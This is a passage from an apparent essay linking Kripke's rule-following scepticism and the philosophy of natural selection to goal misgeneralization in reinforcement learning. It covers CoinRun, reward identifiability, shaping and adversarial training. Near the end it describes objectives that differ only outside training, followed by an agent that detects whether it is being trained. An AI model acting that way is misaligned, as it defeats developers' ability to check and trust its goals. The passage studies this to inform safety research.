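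Larger models behaved differently when Barman and colleagues put the rule for column addition in the prompt and asked for every intermediate step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of 5-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. With a constant chance of a slip at each digit, accuracy would fall from 90% to about 48%, so repeated slips could explain most of the drop. They could not explain Llama-3.1-70B's drop from 82% to zero, because the same calculation predicts 25%. Correct answers were also weak evidence that a model had followed the rule, since only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct 5-digit sums came with a correct sequence of steps.

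Their word problems give the clearest evidence that a model can fail to extend a rule without having learned a different one. In one, Janet produces $a$ eggs a day, eats $b$, bakes with $c$ and sells the rest for $d$ dollars each. The model had to write the general formula, $(a-b-c)d$, and then apply its own formula to new numbers in a different story. Qwen3-32B wrote the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. It then got 181 of those 191 right with ordinary numbers, but only 90 under the most demanding numerical conditions. The formulas were the same in both conditions, so the additional errors were probably errors of calculation. Kripke's sceptic could still say that the model attached some quus-like meaning to its minus sign, but there would be reason to believe this only if it predicted which wrong answers the model gave.

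## The view that training selects whichever feature does the causal work

The record of a CoinRun agent that has collected ten thousand coins fits both Coin and Wall. It does not show which feature of the image the network responded to when it produced the moves, and that feature may have been the wall. If so, one can argue that training strengthened wall-tracking, even though the developers gave every reward for the coin. On this causal view, what a system learns depends on what caused the rewarded behaviour as well as on which behaviour was rewarded.

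Philosophers have argued over the same question about natural selection, because two traits often occur in exactly the same animals.

### Selection of and selection for

In a hypothetical population, some organisms have hearts that pump blood and make thumping noises, and the others do neither. Pumping and thumping are locally coextensive, meaning that the same organisms in this population have both traits. Some generations later, every organism has a heart. Both traits have spread equally, although only pumping blood kept the organisms alive.

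In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober uses this example to explain a distinction he introduced in 1984. There is selection of a trait if the individuals that have it are, on average, better able to survive and reproduce than those that lack it. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. In the example, there was selection of both traits but selection for only one of them, pumping blood.

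Sober (2008) points out in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* that only the definition of "selection for" includes the word "cause", so its logic differs from that of "selection of". If there was selection of a trait, there was also selection of any other trait that the same organisms had. This inference fails for "selection for". Philosophers call such a phrase intensional because replacing one term with a coextensive one can make a true sentence false.

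Sober also describes a toy that contains large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. The toy has several discs with holes in them, and the holes get smaller from the top disc to the bottom one. When someone shakes the toy, the green balls fall to the bottom and the red balls stay at the top. Colour and size are coextensive here, but the holes stop a ball because of its size. If reaching the bottom counts as success, there is selection for being small but not for being green.

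### The argument against selection for

Polar bears are white, and they match their surroundings. In *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings* (London Review of Books, 2007), the philosopher Jerry Fodor asked which of these two traits had been selected for, and said he knew of no version of Darwin's theory that could settle the question.

When two traits occur together, a breeder's intentions can settle which one is being selected for. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor imagines Granny, who breeds zinnias to sell at market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots. Granny is still selecting for market value, because that is what she has in mind, and she may know nothing about the roots. Natural selection has no intentions that could settle the question this way.

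Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini extended the argument in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Sober reconstructs it for two locally coextensive traits, T and T*, as follows:

1. If there is selection for T but not for T*, certain counterfactuals must be true. These are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances, roughly that T would have spread and T* would not if the two had come apart.
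2. Such counterfactuals can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about selection for traits.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about selection for traits.

So there is never selection for T without selection for T*. For the bears, the relevant counterfactuals are about environments of another colour. If the ice had been orange, a bear that succeeded because it matched its background would have needed orange fur.

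The fourth premise rests on the claim that a trait's value depends heavily on circumstances. Being green helps an animal on a green background, but good camouflage can also hide it from a mate. Being big makes it harder to flee. Fodor sees no general truth about whether big animals do better than small ones, so he thinks the counterfactuals can't follow from one.

### Causes without a selecting mind

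Sober accepts the first and third premises and disputes what the argument says about laws. Biologists have general models of when selection for a trait will occur. One is a simplified version of R. A. Fisher's model of sex ratios, in which mating is random, sons and daughters take the same resources to rear, and parents produce either all sons or all daughters. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so when males outnumber females, the average female has more offspring than the average male, and there will be selection for producing daughters. The model supports counterfactuals about populations that never existed. Sober regards it as a mathematical truth, so some philosophers would refuse to call it a law. The second premise is false if they are right, because counterfactuals then don't need laws, and the fourth is false if they are wrong.

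A trait can cause survival without anyone choosing it. In *It Got Eaten* (2010), Godfrey-Smith considers an animal that a predator ate because its outer colour made it easy to see. The same genes also gave some internal part a distinctive colour, but nothing ever saw it, so only the outer colour contributed to the death. If this can be true of one animal, it can be true of a thousand, and then the inner colour becomes rarer only because it accompanies the outer one. We learn this by following what each trait does in the animal's life. For Godfrey-Smith, the counterfactual about what would have happened without the inner colour only summarizes what we have found.

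Experiments can also separate coextensive traits. Biologists can disable one of two genes that always occur together, then the other, then both, and compare the results. In a letter to the London Review of Books answering Fodor, the philosopher Tim Lewens proposed dyeing polar bears green. If the green bears did just as well, that would be evidence that fur had been useful for its warmth rather than its whiteness.

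Dyeing polar bears green would not separate whiteness from camouflage, since a green bear on ice has neither. Lewens accepted this but denied that it matters. He argued that polar bears are camouflaged because they are white, so there was selection for both. Jerry Coyne and Philip Kitcher similarly traced a chain from altered DNA through proteins and paler fur to better hunting, and saw no need to pick one link as the trait selected for. Being born on a Thursday would not be part of that chain, even if all the pale bears happened to be born on that day. Simon Blackburn chose camouflage, because hares and ptarmigan that change colour with the seasons show that camouflage helps everywhere, while whiteness helps only where it provides camouflage.

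Fodor's example therefore differs from that of the heart. Thumping is a side effect of pumping, whereas whiteness causes the match with the snow. Two coextensive traits can both cause survival if they are links in the same causal chain leading to it.

### Fodor's replies

Fodor replied to Blackburn that we may learn something about polar bears from mountain hares, but the hares played no part in the selection of polar bears. Selection cannot compare situations in which one trait occurs without the other, as people can. Fodor wrote that "Selection doesn't focus: it just happens," meaning that it does not single out one aspect of a bear over another.

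In a reply to critics for the paperback of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini insist that there is a fact about which trait causes fitness and that scientists can often discover it. They deny that Darwin's theory explains how selection could distinguish that trait from coextensive ones. As they read the theory, selection responds only to correlations between traits and fitness, and coextensive traits have the same correlation. This thesis is narrower than the conclusion of Sober's reconstruction, though Sober quotes passages from the book that support the stronger one.

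They also object that if selection for a trait simply means that the trait causes reproductive success, as Sober defines it, then it cannot explain that success. Likewise, John's being a bachelor does not explain his being an unmarried man, because the two are the same thing.

The theory uses selection for whiteness to explain why white bears are common now, which requires inheritance as well as a reproductive advantage. A trait that helps animals reproduce will not spread if their offspring do not inherit it. The objection would work if the theory instead used selection for whiteness to explain why whiteness helps bears reproduce. Godfrey-Smith replies that no further step is needed for selection to distinguish the useful trait once that trait has caused some animals to outbreed others.

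Fodor had already conceded much of this in a note about a version of Sober's toy in which round marbles pass through round holes. He accepted that how the device works settles what it sorts for. Sober asked why mechanisms in nature could not likewise settle what is selected for. A predator's eyesight seems as good a mechanism as a disc with holes. In their later book, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say that one might equally describe the toy as sorting for colour, although a page earlier they had said that its action does not depend on colour. Their doubts about a general theory of adaptation may still be justified, but there is an answer to the question of which of two particular coextensive traits was selected for.

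### What a reward reinforces

Fodor remarked that "what is selected for" is much like "what is reinforced". The philosophers in this dispute were not writing about neural networks, but one of Fodor's examples resembles CoinRun. He argued that if every big tail a peahen has met was also colourful, selection cannot distinguish a preference for big tails from a preference for colourful ones. On the causal view, if her brain responded to size and that response led her to good mates, there was selection for responding to size.

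Applied to CoinRun, the causal view gives two true answers, because the rewards had a chain of causes. The agent was rewarded because it touched the coin, and it touched the coin because of its moves, which we can suppose came from a computation that detected the wall. Touching the coin and tracking the wall both caused the reward, just as camouflage and white fur both helped the bear. But only the wall-detecting computation is part of the network, so only that computation remains when the agent is put in a level where the coin is elsewhere.

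Training also has both of the things that Fodor thought could support claims about selection for a trait: agents with intentions (the developers) and an exact general law (the rule by which the algorithm changes the network). The intentions and the law can give different answers about what was selected for. Granny's purpose determines what she is breeding for, but not which features of a zinnia bring in the money. Similarly, the developers' purpose was Coin, but that doesn't determine which computation earned the rewards. On the causal view, then, training has a determinate outcome, but it need not be the one the developers intended.

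This view bears on the indifference assumption in Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem, because a developer who could identify the computations behind the rewarded moves would have reason to expect some successful agents rather than others. Brown and Young found that preferences from a first stage of training persisted through a second. This fits the view, since an established preference would have produced many of the moves that later earned rewards.

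A record of successes is not enough to identify their cause. Wall-detection was only a supposition, and a general tendency to move right would better explain why Koch and colleagues' agent kept running through the permeable wall. A researcher can test such explanations by holding one of a network's internal signals fixed while leaving the rest alone, as geneticists do with genes.

### Features that are hard to separate

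Such an experiment can give a clear result without identifying either objective. Suppose a single unit in the network receives a coin signal and a wall signal and makes the agent move. The table shows whether the agent still moves in an ordinary level when a researcher switches off one or both signals.

| The unit needs | Coin signal off | Wall signal off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|
| the wall signal only | moves | stops | stops |
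| both signals | stops | stops | stops |
| either signal | moves | moves | stops |

If the unit needs both signals, each was a cause of the rewarded moves, and an agent that sees the coin in one place and the wall in another may pursue neither. If either signal is enough, switching off just one makes no difference, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither was a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Sober acknowledges that it may be a problem for counterfactual analyses of causation. The three experiments together still show how the unit works, but "Coin or Wall?" is then the wrong question to ask about what training reinforced.

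Researchers cannot always predict the effect of a joint feature from the effects of its parts. Gibb (2014), in *The causal criterion of property identity and the substraction of powers*, argues that combining two properties can take away some of their causal powers. She uses this to argue against the principle that properties with the same powers are the same property. For a trained network, researchers would therefore have to test the combination itself.

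Features linked by a law of nature pose a different difficulty, because an experimenter may be unable to change one without the other. Suppose a controller earns rewards for keeping the gas in a rigid, sealed tank below a certain temperature. In such a tank, pressure rises and falls with temperature. If the controller's only input is a pressure gauge, the rewarded actions depend on pressure readings, and training reinforces a response to pressure. An experimenter can establish this by tracing the controller's wiring, without separating pressure from temperature in the tank. The difference matters if the tank later leaks, because the pressure can then fall while the gas stays hot. As with Coin and Wall, whether the two objectives differ in intension depends on which cases count as possible, and here that means whether leaking tanks do.

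The hardest cases involve properties that coincide in every possible situation. For example, a closed, straight-sided figure has three angles if and only if it has three sides. Sober argued in 1982 that a machine could respond to one of these properties and not the other. *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory* (Marshall 2022) describes the machine. A piece of wire goes first into a detector that passes only closed, straight-sided figures, then into one that passes straight-sided pieces only if they have three angles. Sober concluded that a wire comes out because it is a closed, straight-sided figure with three angles, not because it is one with three sides, so the two properties must be distinct.

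Marshall replies that by the time the wire is in the last detector, its being closed has already had its effect, and only its three angles matter. The two facts produced the result together, but this does not show that their conjunction, being a triangle, produced it. Having three angles also does not by itself guarantee having three sides, since an open figure with four sides has three angles. The machine is sensitive to a difference that shows up in possible wires, though only when we consider the machine's parts separately.

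Clarke (2019) argues in *The Correlation Argument for Reductionism* that if a cause is whatever makes a difference to its effect, then properties that necessarily occur together have the same causes and effects. On this account of causes, rewards cannot have come from satisfying Coin rather than Coin-91. Some philosophers would reject the account, but Clarke thinks that doing so would make it mysterious how we learn about causes at all.

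A causal test could still distinguish two networks that follow these objectives. Suppose one contains a component that checks whether 91 is prime before the agent sets off. Forcing that component to output "yes" would send the agent to the wall as well as the coin. The test detects a difference between the computations, as it did between the parts of Sober's machine, but the reward could not have favoured either objective.

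### Where training differs from evolution

Godfrey-Smith quotes Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's claim that Darwin's account of evolution and the psychologist B. F. Skinner's account of learning by reinforcement "are identical in all but name". He accepts a resemblance, since both describe trial and error, but says one theory can be right and the other wrong. Training a network by gradients resembles evolution even less. It can proceed with a single network that has no rivals and leaves no offspring. Fodor also says that creatures win or lose competitions with all their traits, and selection cannot hold the other traits constant. A gradient algorithm, by contrast, calculates a separate adjustment for each weight, the adjustable numbers in the network, from how a small change in that weight would have altered the probability of the action.

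A small model shows what this does to the causal view. Let $c$ and $w$ be the strengths of a coin signal and a wall signal, and let $u$ and $v$ be the weights that connect them to the action of moving right. A constant $b$ represents a preference for moving right whatever is on the screen. The agent moves right with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=b+uc+vw.$$

If it does so and the reward exceeds expectation by $G$, a simple policy-gradient rule changes the weights by

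$$\Delta u=\alpha G(1-p)c,\qquad \Delta v=\alpha G(1-p)w,\qquad \Delta b=\alpha G(1-p),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the steps. Start with $b=0$, $u=0$ and $v=1$, and let both signals have strength 1. The wall signal alone favours moving right, and the coin signal has no effect. The agent moves right with probability 0.73. If $\alpha G=1$, the rewarded move raises $v$ from 1 to 1.27, as the causal view would lead one to expect. But it also raises $u$ from 0 to 0.27. The coin signal gains as much as the wall signal, although it did nothing to produce the move.

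The rule credits a signal for being active when a rewarded action occurs, whether or not the signal contributed to the action. In the model, a signal that merely accompanied the rewarded move therefore gains influence over later moves. A gene can also spread without helping its bearer, but only because the bearer's offspring inherit it along with something useful, and spreading this way does not make the gene begin to affect survival. The causal view is right, however, about how the detectors themselves are trained. The adjustment to any weight inside the coin detector is proportional to $u$, so the detector does not improve until the network has begun to use its output.

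The constant preference also rises to 0.27. It gains from every rewarded move to the right, while a coin signal gains only when the coin is in view. This may partly explain why agents trained on ordinary CoinRun levels kept running right. Real networks have far more weights and interacting layers, so the model cannot establish that this happened. But it shows that what a reward reinforces depends on which signals the network already computes, how strong they are and how often they are active, as well as on which of them produced the move.

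## How far varied training environments narrow the objective

A developer who suspects that an agent follows Wall can separate Wall from Coin by moving the coin in some training levels. If another unintended objective still fits, the developer can build levels that separate that one too. An optimist about training can therefore argue that enough variation fixes the objective's intension over all the environments that matter, even though the developer runs only finitely many of them. This argument holds only if developers can build environments where the differences between objectives show up, and if training responds to those differences.

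### Working back from behaviour to reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function and gets behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way: an observer watches an agent that behaves optimally and tries to infer its reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. Let $R$ be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ the same table for an agent that always takes action $a$. Then $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

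$$(P_\pi-P_a)\,V\ge 0,\qquad\text{where } V=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R.$$

$V$ lists the long-run value of each state under $\pi$, so the condition means that no change of action would lead to better states on average. If $R$ is zero everywhere, then $V$ is zero too and the condition holds for every policy, so zero reward is consistent with any behaviour.

These results also limit a trainer who rewards behaviour. Suppose two objectives make exactly the same policies optimal in every training environment, which is the goal-environment ambiguity of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An observer who watches an optimal agent in those environments cannot tell which objective it pursues. Neither can a trainer whose feedback depends only on behaviour, because agents that pursue either objective can earn the same scores. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021, revised 2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization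 in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, similarly connect this ambiguity to their CoinRun results.

Proofs that an observer can identify an agent's reward function are less useful to a trainer than to an observer, because they rest on the assumption that the agent behaves optimally and maximizes a single reward function from a known class. The trainer has to produce an optimal agent, and has no guarantee that the agent's behaviour comes from any function in that class.

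### Ambiguity that further environments remove

Amin and Singh distinguish two sources of ambiguity. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the environments tried so far do not distinguish two reward functions, and further environments can remove it. Representational unidentifiability remains after every possible experiment, because zero reward fits any behaviour and multiplying a reward function by a positive constant does not change which behaviour it fits.

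One of their examples concerns an agent in a grid of squares that always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. Either only $x$ is rewarding, or another square $y$ may be rewarding too, but less so, and the agent visits it only when it lies on a shortest path to $x$. Changing the walls can show which is true. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that $y$ has some value. In another, the agent heads for $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4 steps away, which also limits how much less $y$ can be worth.

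Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they make the same policies optimal in every environment with the same states. The definition resembles sameness of intension, with environments as indices and the set of optimal policies as the extension at each one, though Amin and Singh do not mention Carnap. They prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, gives an equivalent function. If rewards depend only on the state, no other functions are equivalent. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are equivalent.

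An experimenter who could make any action lead anywhere would need few environments to find the relative rewards an agent assigns to states. To compare two states, the experimenter lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other. A single environment can contain many such pairs, so each round halves the candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to the best state or the worst. The odds at which it switches give that state's reward on a scale from 0 (the worst state) to 1 (the best). For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the whole procedure takes about twenty environments.

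Those twenty environments determine what the agent will do in infinitely many others only because we assume that the agent gives each state a number that is the same in every environment. This assumption excludes an objective such as "touch the coin in these twenty environments and the wall in all others". Kripke's sceptic would ask what justifies excluding it, and the twenty experiments do not justify it.

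Real experimenters can also change much less about the environment. In Amin and Singh's tests, the experimenter could add and remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze but could not make a step carry the agent from one corner to another. The agent's rewards were 10 for one square, 1 for five others and 0 for the rest. Even the best of many attempts to infer them from a single maze got at least one square wrong by more than 5 points on average.

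### Scaling, constants and potential shaping

Adding a constant to the reward is harmless in Amin and Singh's setting because the agent collects rewards forever. In a game that ends, it can change which behavior is best. Suppose CoinRun gave 10 points for the coin and one extra point for every time step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that collected the coin on the hundredth step, ending the game, would score about 67 points, and one that survived all 1,000 steps without touching the coin would score about 100.

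Developers often want to add rewards for progress, so that an agent gets some feedback before it first succeeds. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to do this safely, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They assign a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state, and pay the agent for changes in it:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

In a toy level with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent can start by taking a gem worth 5 points, which ends the level, or by climbing to a ledge, which earns nothing. From the ledge, it can take a coin worth 10 points, which also ends the level. The potential is 2 at the start, 6 on the ledge and 0 once the level is over.

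| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| start to gem | 5 | 5 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = 3 |
| start to ledge | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4 |
| ledge to coin | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 6 = 4 |

Under the original rewards, the gem route is worth 5 and the coin route 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under the shaped rewards, they are worth 3 and 3.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7. Each loses 2 points, which is the potential of the starting state. Every route in every level loses the potential of its starting state, because the potential of each state along the way enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. All routes from the same start therefore lose the same amount, so shaping doesn't change which route is best.

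The potential has to be zero in states that end the level. If it were 10 after taking the gem, the gem route would be worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 12, and the agent would take the gem instead of the coin.

Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged whatever the environment's dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. Varying the dynamics therefore cannot reveal whether an optimal agent pursues $R$ or $R'$. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that adding anything else to the rewards may change the best policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the dynamics are partly known. In principle, then, varied dynamics can expose every additive difference between reward functions except shaping.

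Amin and Singh's list omits shaping because they consider only rewards that depend on a single state, while a shaping term normally depends on two. If the potential has the same value $c$ everywhere, the term reduces to the constant $(\gamma-1)c$, which is on their list. Which rewards remain possible after all experiments therefore depends partly on which functions we admit as candidates. Whether $R$ and a shaped version of it count as different goals is a question for the finer logics of content.

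### What different kinds of feedback leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much one could learn about a reward function from an unlimited supply of each of various kinds of data. They treat each kind of data as a function $f$ that maps the true reward function to observations. Two reward functions are indistinguishable if $f$ gives the same result for both. This ambiguity is harmless if both also give the same answer for whatever one wants to compute, such as the best policy.

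| Data from one fixed environment | Changes to the reward function that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| exact total score of every possible episode | shaping with zero potential at every starting state; any change to unreachable transitions |
| noisy comparisons between pairs of episodes | shaping with equal potential at every starting state; any change to unreachable transitions |
| all the optimal actions in every state | any change that leaves the same actions optimal |

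In the noisy comparisons, a judge picks the worse episode fairly often if the scores are close and rarely if they are far apart. This noise makes the data more informative, because the frequency of mistakes shows how much better one episode is, while a judge who never erred would reveal only which one is better. Imperfect agents can be informative for the same reason. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch propose a way to resolve the ambiguity for agents with entropy regularization, a bonus for keeping their choices partly random. As Skalse and colleagues point out, they also found that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity.

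Unreachable transitions are those that can never occur in the environment, such as touching a coin halfway along the level in ordinary CoinRun. Even the exact score of every possible episode in ordinary levels does not constrain the reward for that event, so Coin and Wall can both fit. This ambiguity does no harm while the levels stay ordinary, but it starts to matter when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues find that in a fixed environment, most of the data sources they examine suffice for computing an optimal policy.

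### When the difference is two per cent

Suppose 2% of training levels have a displaced coin, each coin earns one point, and an agent that follows Wall misses every displaced coin. That agent earns an average of 0.98 points per level, while an agent that follows Coin earns 1.00. Whether such a small difference changes what the agent learns depends partly on how close training comes to the best possible score.

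Abdel Sadek and colleagues model imperfect training as a process that may stop at any policy whose average score is within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. They prove that if the share of levels that distinguish the true goal from a proxy is at most $\varepsilon$, the process may stop at a policy that is optimal for the proxy. In the example, training may stop at a policy that follows Wall if the margin is 0.02 or more. Training that reliably gets closer than that to the best score rules Wall out. The score gap in CoinRun itself would be even smaller, because the crude right-moving program in Armstrong and colleagues' test got 55.5% of displaced coins by accident. At that rate, following Wall would score about 0.991.

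An algorithm that compared the two finished policies over enough levels would choose Coin, however small the difference. But reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single policy using the episodes it happens to play. An agent that nearly always runs right will rarely detour to a displaced coin and receive the reward for reaching it. If it makes that detour in 1% of levels with a displaced coin, and such levels are 2% of the total, only one episode in 5,000 provides evidence of that reward. Displaced coins may have more effect early in training, when the agent still acts more or less at random and makes more detours.

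In experiments, a share of 2% prevented most of the failures in CoinRun but was too small in two of the three grid worlds that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested. In the third grid world, much longer training lowered the required share only slightly.

An agent can average 0.98 and still fail completely in some levels. Regret, the shortfall from the best possible score in a given level, is zero for a Wall-follower when the coin is at the wall and one point when it is elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore studied training against an adversary, a program that looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Against a Wall-follower, it picks levels with displaced coins, and the agent's average score falls from 0.98 towards zero. They prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best score on any mixture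 of the levels the adversary could have chosen. The proof assumes that the policy can observe the whole level, though a weaker version covers agents that see only part of it.

In practice the adversary has to find the levels that distinguish the objectives and estimate the regret in them. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the top left corner, every adversarial method tested prevented the failure when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The best method edited existing levels and calculated regret exactly, and it was robust in all three grid worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. But the exact calculation required solving each level with a separate program, which is impossible for most interesting tasks. When the same method instead estimated regret from the best score any earlier attempt had achieved, it did worse in one grid world than ordinary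 training without an adversary.

The range of variation matters as well as its frequency. Shah and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and those agents later collected coins placed anywhere. In Langosco and colleagues' version of the maze, the cheese appeared at random within a region in the top right corner. Agents trained this way still used the location as a guide unless the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer reliably contained the cheese. The successful CoinRun agents' training also fitted another objective, "touch the coin if it is in the last fifth of the level, and otherwise the wall".

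### Robust agents and causal models

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to that environment, provided it is told what has changed. A causal model specifies what depends on what and how strongly. The smaller the agent's regret, the more accurate the model must be. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a new ward where all the patients have had some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

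The proof shows how to extract the agent's model by watching its decisions change. For example, suppose a forecaster says "rain" or "dry" and earns a point for being right. The forecaster believes it will rain with probability $p$, which we don't know. We announce that we will make it rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leave the weather alone. The probability of rain is now $q+(1-q)p$, and a forecaster who wants points should switch from "dry" to "rain" when this passes one half. If the switch comes at $q=0.375$, then $p$ must be 0.2. Richens and Everitt apply this method to mixtures of many interventions and recover the whole causal structure behind the score, including variables the agent never observes directly.

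The calculation depends on knowing what the forecaster wants. Someone who gets half as much for a correct "rain" as for a correct "dry" should switch to "rain" when its probability reaches two thirds. If that person believes $p$ is about 0.47, they also switch at $q=0.375$. An experiment that made it rain with probability $q$ and kept it dry otherwise could separate the two forecasters, because their beliefs about the natural weather would no longer matter. Richens and Everitt do not attempt this, because they assume the utility function is known and fixed.

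Their theorem therefore concerns what an agent knows once it performs well by a given utility function under all the changes considered. It does not show that training will produce an agent that pursues that function. They also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility function defined on the environment's variables. A good model of how CoinRun works would be as useful for pursuing Wall as for pursuing Coin. Training in more varied environments may thus improve an agent's knowledge without determining what the agent uses it for.

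The theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as forecasts and classifications, so it does not apply to games like CoinRun. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend further. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. "Mediation" here means that the agent's decision affects its score through the environment.

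### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Even if we know exactly what an agent maximizes, we may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent maximizes a utility we can observe in the training environment, and that its internal model of the world correctly predicts the effects of its decisions there. They then ask which decisions we can rule out in another environment.

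In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and recovery also depends on blood pressure. Developers now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at the healthy level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that predict identical results in training, for every combination of treatment, blood pressure and recovery. With the second drug, the models disagree about which treatment is better. Their equations imply these recovery rates:

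| Setting | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| training, according to both models | 40% | 60% |
| with the second drug, according to model A | 20% | 80% |
| with the second drug, according to model B | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model A would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with model B would choose treatment 0, although both have the objective of helping the patients recover. We could not tell from their behavior in training which of the two we have. If the AI harmed the new patients, the cause would be its mistaken beliefs, even though the harm would look like goal misgeneralization.

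Across all the models that fit the training data, the AI's estimate of how much treatment 1 improves the recovery rate lies between −40 and +80 percentage points, compared with −100 to +100 without data. In other cases, the range excludes zero, which rules out one of the decisions. Bellot and colleagues prove that data from more environments tighten these bounds, which makes the optimist's case for variation precise.

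They also relax the assumption about utility. Suppose the AI has learned to pursue some proxy for recovery. If nothing links the proxy to recovery, the bounds return to −100 and +100, and we can't infer anything about the AI's choices for the new patients from observing it. If at least 90% of patients who recover also count as successes by the proxy, whatever their treatment and blood pressure, the bounds narrow to −64 and +82. An assumption like this has to come from outside the behavioural data.

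### Cases nobody can stage

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that once someone has identified the levels that distinguish the goals, developers can train in them and rely on the reward there. If the proxy works as well as the intended goal in every level available before release, neither frequent variation nor a clever adversary will help. They suggest other methods may then be necessary, and point to research on agents that notice an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do.

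Simulators are a common source of such gaps. Suppose that in a simulator a jump lands on the left or the right platform with equal probability. One reward function gives 10 points for landing on the left and none for the right, and another does the reverse. The jump is worth 5 points on average under both, so agents pursuing either one behave identically. If the jump always lands on the left in the real world, it is worth 10 points to one agent and nothing to the other. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, the average reward for an action could be any number, even if we know exactly how an optimal agent behaves under the old dynamics. The result requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, as they do here.

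Developers can sometimes create a training situation without being able to score the agent's behavior in it. In the weather example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the developers have no measurement of sunshine, so the agent's score cannot depend on it directly. Adding reports from hotter countries would vary the temperature, but the developers still could not check what the agent says about the sun. Better instruments can make some hidden facts observable. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. But according to the paper, developers are unlikely ever to be able to observe everything they want to ask about.

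The developers may not know what will change, either. Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent learns that part of its environment has changed, but not how, the developers cannot rule out any decision it might make, however much data they have from the original environment. Telling the agent what the new patients are like, for instance how many have healthy blood pressure, can make some predictions possible again.

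Some objectives also differ from the intended one only outside training, so no added training level can rule them out. For example, "touch the coin in training levels and the wall in all others" requires the coin in any level the developers add to training. An agent can follow this objective only if something in its input shows whether it is in training, because its policy responds to nothing else. Developers can try to remove such clues, but adding more levels will not remove a clue that is present in all of them.

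## The view that the learner's prior assumptions settle the choice

Agents trained on ordinary CoinRun levels could have learned to touch the coin until a certain date and the wall from then on, since no training level ruled out that objective. But the agents that researchers tested kept running to the right, which is much simpler behavior.

One answer to the sceptic builds on regularities like this. On this view, cases alone never single out an objective, but every learning algorithm also favours some of the hypotheses that fit its data, because it reaches them sooner, gives them more weight or cannot represent the others. Machine-learning researchers call this an inductive bias. Cases and bias together can select a single objective, and the indifference assumption in Friedl and colleagues' theorem fails for developers who know the bias.

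Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, shows what the bias contributes. Let $D$ be a training record that Coin and some rival objective $X$ fit equally well. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{Coin}\mid D)}{P(X\mid D)}=\frac{P(\text{Coin})}{P(X)}.$$

If a learner starts with odds of a thousand to one in favour of Coin, the odds are still a thousand to one after a million ordinary levels, so they must come from something other than the record.

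### Grue and entrenchment

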